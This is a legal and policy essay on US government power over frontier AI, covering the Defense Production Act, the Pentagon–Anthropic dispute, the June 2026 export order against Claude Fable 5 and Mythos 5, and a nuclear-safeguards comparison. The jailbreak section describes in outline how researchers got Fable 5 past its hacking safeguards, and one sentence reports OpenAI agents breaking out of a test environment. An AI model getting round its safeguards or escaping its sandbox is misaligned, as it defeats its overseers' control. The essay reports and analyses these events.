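The leading case on how far a president can go without Congress arose from the Korean War, as did the DPA. In April 1952 steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman feared that the army in Korea would run short of ammunition. He ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power must come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that neither authorized the seizure. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize companies to settle strikes and decided against it.

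Lawyers now rely mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. In his view, a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will.

The president could make a good case that Congress had authorized a reporting duty under section 705, or a priority order for computing time that the military really needed. The case for an order to halt a training run because the model might be dangerous would be much weaker, unless a court accepted LawAI's aggressive reading of Title I. Without that reading, the president would have to rely on constitutional powers alone, which the Supreme Court found insufficient when Truman seized steel mills during the Korean War.

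The DPA provides an even weaker legal basis for taking over an AI laboratory. In 1952 the act let the government requisition property, but Truman's lawyers told the Court that the procedure was too cumbersome for the emergency. Congress let the power expire the next year. So Baker is right that people exaggerate when they describe today's act as a way to nationalize industry. Other statutes, including those on exports and economic emergencies, let presidents forbid transactions.

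### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Defense Department threatened to use the act to make Anthropic, a frontier developer, loosen its restrictions on military use of its AI. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" within three days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused on February 26.

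Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly that day that the department had threatened to invoke the DPA to force the company to remove its safeguards. It had also threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. He pointed out the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other as a danger.

Anthropic could have challenged an order under Title I. The Commerce Department's regulations let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its two restrictions were such terms, and that a version of Claude retrained to ignore them would be an item it did not supply. The government could have replied that the statute lets it require suppliers to accept orders, and that the Commerce Department can change its regulations.

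Baker also expects companies to raise free speech objections to new uses of the act, and he suggests the FBI's dispute with Apple as a model. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple argued that this was compelled speech. The FBI then found another way into the phone and dropped the case, so no appeals court decided whether the government can make a company write code.

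Hegseth used the supply chain label instead. On March 3 he determined that Claude posed a significant risk, and three days later his department ordered its removal from military systems within 180 days. Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief that he had issued two designations under two statutes, so the dispute went to two courts, which reached opposite results.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation on March 26. She found evidence that the department was punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in the press, which she called "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. In August she struck that designation down, finding that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation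 was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business with it.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered the other designation, which rests on a 2018 law about the security of government purchases. In April it refused to suspend the designation during the case, although it thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)). On September 25 it ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority rejected the retaliation claim and accepted Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during a military operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

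Anthropic has asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

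The September ruling concerns the government's power as a customer. Under it, the Pentagon may exclude a product whose terms it dislikes, and Anthropic may keep those terms and sell to everyone else. But Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. The dispute is good evidence that a government can put heavy pressure on a frontier developer. Because the Pentagon used that pressure against two of the company's own limits on dangerous uses, the dispute is poor evidence that such pressure makes AI safer.

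### Agreements to slow down

Section 708 might help companies that want to agree to restrain themselves. In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. On September 18 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the public statements amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, but Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

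The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products could qualify. The subscribers must first show an agreement. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that parallel behavior is not enough on its own, so four executives who say similar things in public have not necessarily agreed to anything. Companies may also lobby the government together, even for rules that would reduce competition, but that protection does not cover a private deal to hold back models.

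If the subscribers proved such a deal, good intentions might not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a case about a professional society that barred engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society said price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to weigh this argument because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. AI companies could try to distinguish a joint safety standard from an agreement to produce less, but a plain agreement to slow down would be hard to defend.

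LawAI suggested in 2024 that section 708 could protect this kind of arrangement, including a voluntary agreement to pause or pace increases in the size of training runs.

1. The president, or an official with delegated power, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense or its preparedness programs.
2. The government consults the companies and sponsors the agreement.
3. The attorney general, after consulting the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, finds that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the same purpose.
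4. Officials monitor how the companies carry it out, and only actions within the approved agreement are protected.

The Maritime Administration has long used the section for agreements with shipping companies about carrying military cargo, though Baker saw no apparent record of its use before the pandemic. In August 2020 FEMA sponsored another agreement, which let companies coordinate the supply of masks, medicines and vaccines. Baker thinks the section is so confusing that its drafters might have meant to deter people from using it.

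The initial finding is easy to make. In his memorandum of June 11, 2026, on munitions, Trump stated that "conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense" (The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*). A president could say the same about models that can break into critical infrastructure. It would be harder to show that slowing AI down would "help provide for the national defense", as section 708 requires, because many officials think American security depends on staying ahead of China. A short joint delay while software companies repair flaws would be easier to justify than an open-ended pause.

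Section 708 is not a defense to the September lawsuit. It protects companies when they develop or carry out an agreement that the government has sponsored, and the government had sponsored none when the executives spoke. It would be valuable for future agreements because it offers a defense against private plaintiffs as well as prosecutors. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies could use guidance to judge what the government is likely to prosecute, but subscribers could still sue.

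An agreement under section 708 would not protect companies from European competition law or slow down a Chinese developer that had not joined. It would also need the administration's support. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November proposal for legislation "regulatory capture", so the government may not want to sponsor a slowdown even if the companies do.

### Renewal

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it, and recent renewals have been short. The act lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then extended it to January 30, 2026, and later to September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The latest extension, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), runs only to December 11, 2026. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports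 that this extension was part of a stopgap spending bill that became law in early September.

Section 708 has no expiry date, so companies could still seek an approved agreement after a lapse. The powers to prioritize contracts and subsidize production would stop. Section 705 is on the list of provisions that expire, but its text lets the president keep collecting information for two years after the act ends, so its status during a lapse would be arguable.

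A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April for a bill that would renew the act until September 2031. By mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. The House bill would let the president use Title I's priority powers only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. That limit might have made it harder to threaten Anthropic with a priority order in February, but it would not be a large obstacle for a determined president, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves and dozens are already in force.

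## Export controls and the June 2026 order against Anthropic

The Defense Production Act gives a president little power to stop an AI model, but export controls can stop one quickly. These rules require a company to get a government license before it sends certain goods or information to foreigners. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models three days after their release.

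### From a voluntary framework to a worldwide withdrawal

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the NSA would decide which models are covered, using a classified test of hacking ability. Developers could let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The period was reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied against it, according to *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (Chatham House, 2026).

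Section 3(c) of the order disclaimed any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer covered only the powers in that section, and another clause preserved any authority agencies already held under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore use export law ten days later without contradicting the order's text, though doing so contradicted what companies had taken the order to mean.

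On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, to find and fix flaws in important software.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a license before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times (2026) reprinted. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order still allowed to use Fable 5.

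Lutnick wrote again on June 26. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he dropped the Mythos 5 license requirement for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 stayed restricted. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

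Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. Officials could read a list of the organizations that would use Mythos 5. Fable 5 would be open to the whole public, so they had to trust its safeguards, which the two sides disagreed about.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power, had found one for Fable 5, and the government learned of their report.

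*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the administration's account, given by Trump's adviser David Sacks. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Sacks said the company refused. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness". The article also reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking ability.

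Anthropic described something much smaller in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, which had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release, and none had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. A source close to the company told FOX Business that officials gave no details in their first call and asked Anthropic to pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes. The source denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything.

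Later evidence supports Anthropic's view of how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of them, but every model Anthropic tried could do this too, even its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a lot of money at stake, and the tests don't rule out that the other five companies found something worse. Amazon declined to discuss the details.

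There is much less evidence about whether Anthropic refused to cooperate, and most of it is anonymous recollections of phone calls on one Friday. A company told without explanation that it has 90 minutes to withdraw a product might well give an answer that officials take as a refusal.

The order led Anthropic to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic reports that it blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. It also rejects more of programmers' harmless requests. If weaker models could already do the same things, the new classifier probably added little security. Anthropic says that testers at CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the testers thought the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why the department treated a narrow failure as an emergency.

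The two sides also had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily an attacker can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low for added ability, while Sacks's description suggests a high score. With an agreed scale, both sides would have known what evidence to produce, though officials would still have had to work out who was right. The scale should not be left to the companies alone, since it will be used to rate their own products.

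### How export law reached the models

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department its main power over exports with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through detailed regulations. BIS usually publishes a list of controlled items, which any company can check to see whether it needs a license.

BIS can also use an "is informed" letter to privately notify a single company that a certain transaction now needs a license. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that they often come before public restrictions on particular foreign buyers. The Anthropic letter was broader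 than earlier ones, which concerned specific customers, because it covered every foreigner in the world.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

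The order fits the military intelligence rule badly. A risk that Chinese intelligence officers will use Fable 5 is a reason to keep it from them, and perhaps from people who might pass it on, but the order also covered Canadian lawyers and French hospitals. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

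On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked whether the department had gone through the interagency consultation and public notice that the act requires before officials identify an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that an "is informed" letter didn't need one, according to S&P Global (2026). His answer is reasonable for the military intelligence rule, but it doesn't obviously cover the emerging technology provision.

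The order reached people inside the United States through the rule on deemed exports. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in the country, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. For example, a company may need a license to show a controlled chip design to an Indian engineer in its California office. U.S. citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals.

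### Does answering a prompt export anything?

Fable 5's weights stayed on servers Anthropic controlled, and a user in Paris typed a question and got text back. Whether this was an export depends on what the law counts as the item exported, and there are at least three candidates.

| Possible export | Foreign nationals who receive it | How well export law fits |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Anthropic employees who work with them directly | Well, if the weights count as controlled technology |
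| A dangerous answer, such as working attack code | The user who asked for it | Arguably, if it is information needed to make or use a controlled item |
| Access to the running model | Every foreign user | Poorly, because the user never receives the model |

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers the government's authority plausible, most clearly over the model's weights. But controlling the weights affects only a company's foreign staff, who may include the researchers it needs to repair a jailbreak. Controls on the model's answers could reach ordinary users, because the regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. To justify banning all foreign access, Rozenshtein argues, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not be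 trusted to stop the dangerous answers. On his view, the order's legality depends partly on who was right about the jailbreak.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, is more doubtful. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release because it reveals nothing about how the technology works. Someone who chats with Fable 5 never sees its weights, design or source code. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS also advised companies that using software over the internet is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions are still on the bureau's website. The House bill of January 2026 to extend export rules to remote access would have been largely unnecessary if BIS already had this power.

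The government could reply that distillation makes access equivalent to release, since a rival can train its own model on enough of the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer turns it into object code, which they mostly can't. The deemed export rule excludes object code, even though an engineer can partly reconstruct the source from it. So the mere possibility of extracting technology does not amount to a release. This argument is good on the wording of the rule but weaker as a comparison of the risks, because distillation is often quick and cheap, while reconstructing a large program is slow. However, Lutnick's stated concern was military use of the models, not copying, so distillation would be an after-the-fact defense of this order.

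The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on an exception for software that is already widely available. This fits poorly with the essay's main argument, because if users never receive the model when they use it, Anthropic had not distributed it to them, however many users it had.

The two analyses differ less than they first appear to, because Rozenshtein also thinks it "far from clear" that remote use is an export. The Harvard essay makes the stronger argument about access, which is what the order restricted. The department would have had a stronger case if it had controlled the weights and named specific kinds of dangerous output. But such an order would have left Fable 5 available to the public unless Anthropic decided it could not filter those outputs reliably.

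### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated. The legal challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, which had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada. Legion sued in Washington on June 23 and asked a judge to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reports. It argued that the department had exceeded its authority under both the 2018 act and the emergency powers law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

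The Commerce Department lifted the order a week later, which gave Legion most of what it wanted and left little for a judge to stop. No ruling on its claims appears to have followed. Withdrawing an order does not always end a lawsuit over it. In 2024 the Supreme Court let a man continue his suit over the no-fly list even though the FBI had removed him from it, because the FBI had not shown that it wouldn't put him back. Legion could make a similar argument, since nothing prevents Lutnick from sending another letter.

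Legion would also have had a harder case than most people who sue agencies, because the 2018 act exempts export decisions from the general statute that lets courts overturn an agency's action as arbitrary. A challenger has to show that officials exceeded their legal power or violated the Constitution. Showing that they acted on weak evidence isn't enough. Even if a court had accepted everything Anthropic said about the jailbreak, it might have had no ground for setting the order aside unless it also agreed that access is not an export.

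### Why emergency economic powers fit worse

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) also lets a president block many kinds of transactions involving foreigners after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat. The Treasury Department uses the act for sanctions.

IEEPA suits AI better than export law in one respect, because it covers transactions in general and the government need not prove that a technology has been released. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already prohibit some cloud-based services. But the act exempts "informational materials", and that exemption helped to defeat Trump's 2020 orders against TikTok. It is a serious problem for an order against a chatbot, which mostly produces text. Legion argued that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials too.

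Existing emergency declarations don't help much either. The Harvard Law Review essay discusses a 2019 order on threats to American information technology, but that order was designed to keep foreign adversaries' products out of the United States, not to stop American products from leaving. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter, so it could not have acted against a single company in quite the same way.

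The Supreme Court made it riskier to stretch IEEPA in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026. Trump had imposed tariffs on imports from nearly every country under the law's power to "regulate" importation. Six justices ruled that the power to regulate does not include a power to tax. *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources* (Del Terzo, 2026) explains that they disagreed about why. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress and also threatens any licensing of open weights. The three liberal justices reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way.

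The decision does not forbid using IEEPA against AI exports. The act expressly lets presidents prohibit some exports, but it never mentions tariffs. The ruling matters more as a sign of how the justices treat a president who claims a new power under an old law. Six of them rejected such a claim in February, and an order that treats chatting as exporting also depends on a new interpretation.

The decision may also affect the 2018 act. Del Terzo applies Gorsuch's approach, which starts by asking whether the president would have any constitutional power left if the statute did not apply. A president has no inherent power to impose tariffs or to stop a company from selling ordinary civilian products abroad. Technology with clear military uses is different, because the president commands the armed forces. Fable 5 fits both categories, because it is a product for the general public built on a model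 with exceptional hacking ability. The government could also count on the three dissenters, at least in part, since Justice Kavanaugh wrote for them that the major questions doctrine should not apply to national security. A challenger would therefore do better to argue from the ordinary meaning of "export" and "release" than from the doctrine, which only three justices relied on.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

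The order changed how other companies treated requests from the government. On June 26, the day Lutnick partly released Mythos 5, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The administration cleared a broad release on July 8.

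Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the result de facto licensing in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He means that the system is voluntary on paper, but developers need the government's consent in practice. Conner concedes that no single step created it. The administration set up voluntary reviews, punished one company with export controls, asked another to delay, and then gave it permission to proceed.

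The best evidence for this view comes from the administration. According to Sacks, the export order came after Anthropic refused a request to fix or withdraw its model. In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. S&P Global reports that Kessler answered that developers are now aware of the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model if they ignore the voluntary route. A request is hardly voluntary if the official making it can point to an export order against the last company that refused.

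On the other side, OpenAI got its approval quickly, and the government is not known to have refused permission for any model outright. A company can also normally read a license's conditions before it applies, but nobody outside this system could read its conditions. On August 4 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House and agreed to the framework that Trump had ordered in June. According to Fortune (2026), the administration did not plan to publish the framework, and its thresholds and the models it covers were also secret. Smaller AI companies were unhappy because they could not tell whether the rules applied to them.

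In October the framework was still secret. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers, who may see it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for safety because the UK's AI Security Institute tests American models before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had warned in July that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers stayed out, if officials defined covered models too narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks. Outsiders cannot check for these problems without the text.

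On September 29 Trump and the leaders of the largest AI companies signed a set of voluntary safety standards, as CBS News reported in *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. The accord carries no penalties. A company that publicly promised to follow the standards and then ignored them might face a consumer protection suit for deception, but only if the promise was specific enough for a court to judge. The accord does not limit the government either, so Commerce can still send another "is informed" letter to a company that has kept every promise in it.

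### The case against unchecked power

Many critics of the June order accept that a government can have the power to stop a dangerous model, but they object that officials used it without published standards, against one company, and without having to justify themselves to anyone. Anthropic itself wrote on June 12 that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

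Four days before the letter, Heath (2026) criticized Trump's June order in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. The letter confirmed the concern. The administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and it was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. Defense Secretary Hegseth called the export order proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. None of this shows that the Commerce Department acted out of spite, but the department had no rule that applied equally to every model with the same abilities, which would have eased that suspicion.

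Conner gives hypothetical examples of what unchecked discretion could allow. Officials could name the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, a trusted partner with early access to a new model before an election. They could hold back one company's model while approving a rival's, or secretly demand changes to what a model says about politics. Such actions would be very hard to detect, because the list of partners, the standards and the letters can all stay confidential.

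Courts provide some protection. In August Judge Lin wrote in the Pentagon case that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check", as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports. But that ruling came about six months after the dispute began, and a month later an appeals court sided with the Pentagon in the related case. The export order lasted 18 days. A company that needs its product back within a month has a strong reason to settle with officials, even if it gives up the chance of a precedent. Anthropic in effect settled by promising the government earlier access to its models, staff to work alongside official testers, and a significant share of computing power for government research.

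Defenders of the order can fairly answer that an emergency leaves no time for rulemaking. If a jailbreak really had given the public a cyber weapon, a month of public comment would have been far too slow, and publishing the evidence might have taught attackers the technique. That justifies acting first and in private, but not issuing an order with no end date. A federal judge who issues an emergency order without hearing the other side can normally keep it in force for only 14 days before extending it for good cause or holding a hearing. Congress could put a similar limit on orders to withdraw an AI model and require a confidential hearing at which the government has to show its evidence. Conner proposes a similar temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

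The department could do part of this without Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS identify the technical features that make a model worrying and publish them in an existing export category for newly controlled items. Developers could then check their own models before release. But Kessler does not seem keen on more rules. He told a Republican congressman who asked about the bureau's approach that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

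### What the order could and could not reach

The order is strong evidence against the claim that governments have no power over frontier AI. With one letter, officials got a leading model withdrawn in an evening from what Anthropic described as hundreds of millions of people. This worked because one company ran the model itself and was unwilling to risk prosecution, so officials did not need to find the users, seize any computers or understand how the model worked.

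An export order cannot recall model weights once they are public. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on June 9, people around the world would have had copies by June 12. The order also did not cover Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that, by Anthropic's account, could find the same vulnerabilities. Export orders restrict who may use a model, but not what its developer does with it internally. While officials argued with Anthropic about a jailbreak, OpenAI's agents had already broken out of their test environment, and nobody in the government is known to have been aware of it. Chatham House argues that restricting models just before release does nothing to slow the development of the next ones.

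The order was also much broader than its purpose required. It was meant to keep the models from foreign military intelligence, but it took Mythos 5 away from people using it to repair software. Anthropic had offered the European Union access in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the decision "baffling" in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, because the same government was loosening controls on advanced chips for China while cutting off its allies. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, concluded that a country dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Governments that agree have a reason to build their own models or adopt Chinese open ones, and a letter from the Commerce Department would have much less effect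 on either.

Better identity checks would make the next order more precise. If Anthropic had known its users' nationalities, it could have kept Fable 5 running for Americans, and officials could have exempted allies from the start. Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that controls on access turn AI companies into gatekeepers who must monitor users and judge their intentions. But the June order ended quickly partly because it hurt American customers, who complained to Congress and went to court. An order that hurt only foreigners would be easier to issue and could last much longer.

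## What the control of nuclear weapons shows

A letter from the Commerce Department can stop an American company, but it has no force over a developer in China. In his last reply, Baker points to the control of nuclear weapons, where governments did manage to restrain each other. The comparison takes up one sentence of his preamble. How much it proves depends on which parts of the nuclear system restrained governments, and on whether AI has anything like them.

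### How the regime works

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the center of the regime, is a bargain between two groups of countries. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had tested nuclear weapons before 1967, may keep them but promised to negotiate toward disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The Vienna Group of Ten, a group of Western governments, calls these parts of the bargain "equally important and mutually reinforcing". The group counts 146 countries that have taken part in technical cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether the members without nuclear weapons keep their promise.

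For a country without nuclear weapons, the checks work as follows.

1. The government declares its nuclear material and the design of its nuclear plants.
2. Plant operators keep accounts of all material that enters, leaves or stays on the site, and the government reports them to the IAEA.
3. Inspectors compare the accounts with the material. They count and weigh items, take samples, attach seals and review footage from their own cameras.
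4. If the IAEA's board finds that a country has broken its agreement, it can report the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions that bind every UN member.

In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 such checks at over 1,300 sites, in 190 countries.

Secrecy was an obstacle here too, because reactor and enrichment designs are commercially and militarily valuable. The safeguards rules (reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) forbid the IAEA to pass on what it learns to any country, organization or person, except that it may share details with its board and with staff who need them. It can publish more only if the board and the countries concerned consent.

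Supplier rules govern the sale of nuclear equipment. In 1974 India tested a bomb made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. They agree on lists of sensitive goods and normally sell reactors and fuel only to countries that accept full inspections. The rules are voluntary, and members can set them aside for political reasons, as they did in 2008 when they exempted India, which has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

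### What the accounting must detect

The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a bomb. Its safeguards glossary also estimates how long a well-prepared country would need to turn each type of material into metal parts for a weapon.

| Starting material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts |
|---|---|---|
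| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | As above | 1–3 weeks |
| Either material in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Eight kilograms of plutonium would fit in a half-liter bottle. To find out whether that much is missing, inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for:

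missing = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result is almost never exactly zero, because nobody can measure tonnes of dissolved metal perfectly. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. If the measurements have a typical error of 1 percent, the yearly balance is uncertain by about 80 kg, or ten bombs' worth. For inspectors to detect a theft 95 percent of the time, with false alarms only 5 percent of the time, the loss must be about 3.3 times that uncertainty, or 264 kg, enough for 33 bombs. Accounting alone cannot protect a plant of this size, so inspectors also rely on cameras, seals and more frequent checks.

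Some critics think even the target is too loose. Researchers at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, proposed cutting the thresholds for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. That would mean looking for the loss of one kilogram of plutonium.

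### The regime's record

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared that the world might have 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. Today there are nine, made up of the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. About 30 countries have explored or pursued nuclear weapons, including South Africa, which built six bombs and later dismantled them.

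Countries also had other reasons not to build nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan had American protection, and Washington pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end their weapons programs. Countries that never wanted a bomb were also the most willing to sign the treaty. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this difference in a 2016 study and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The treaty probably helped, but it worked alongside alliances and threats that have no obvious equivalent for AI.

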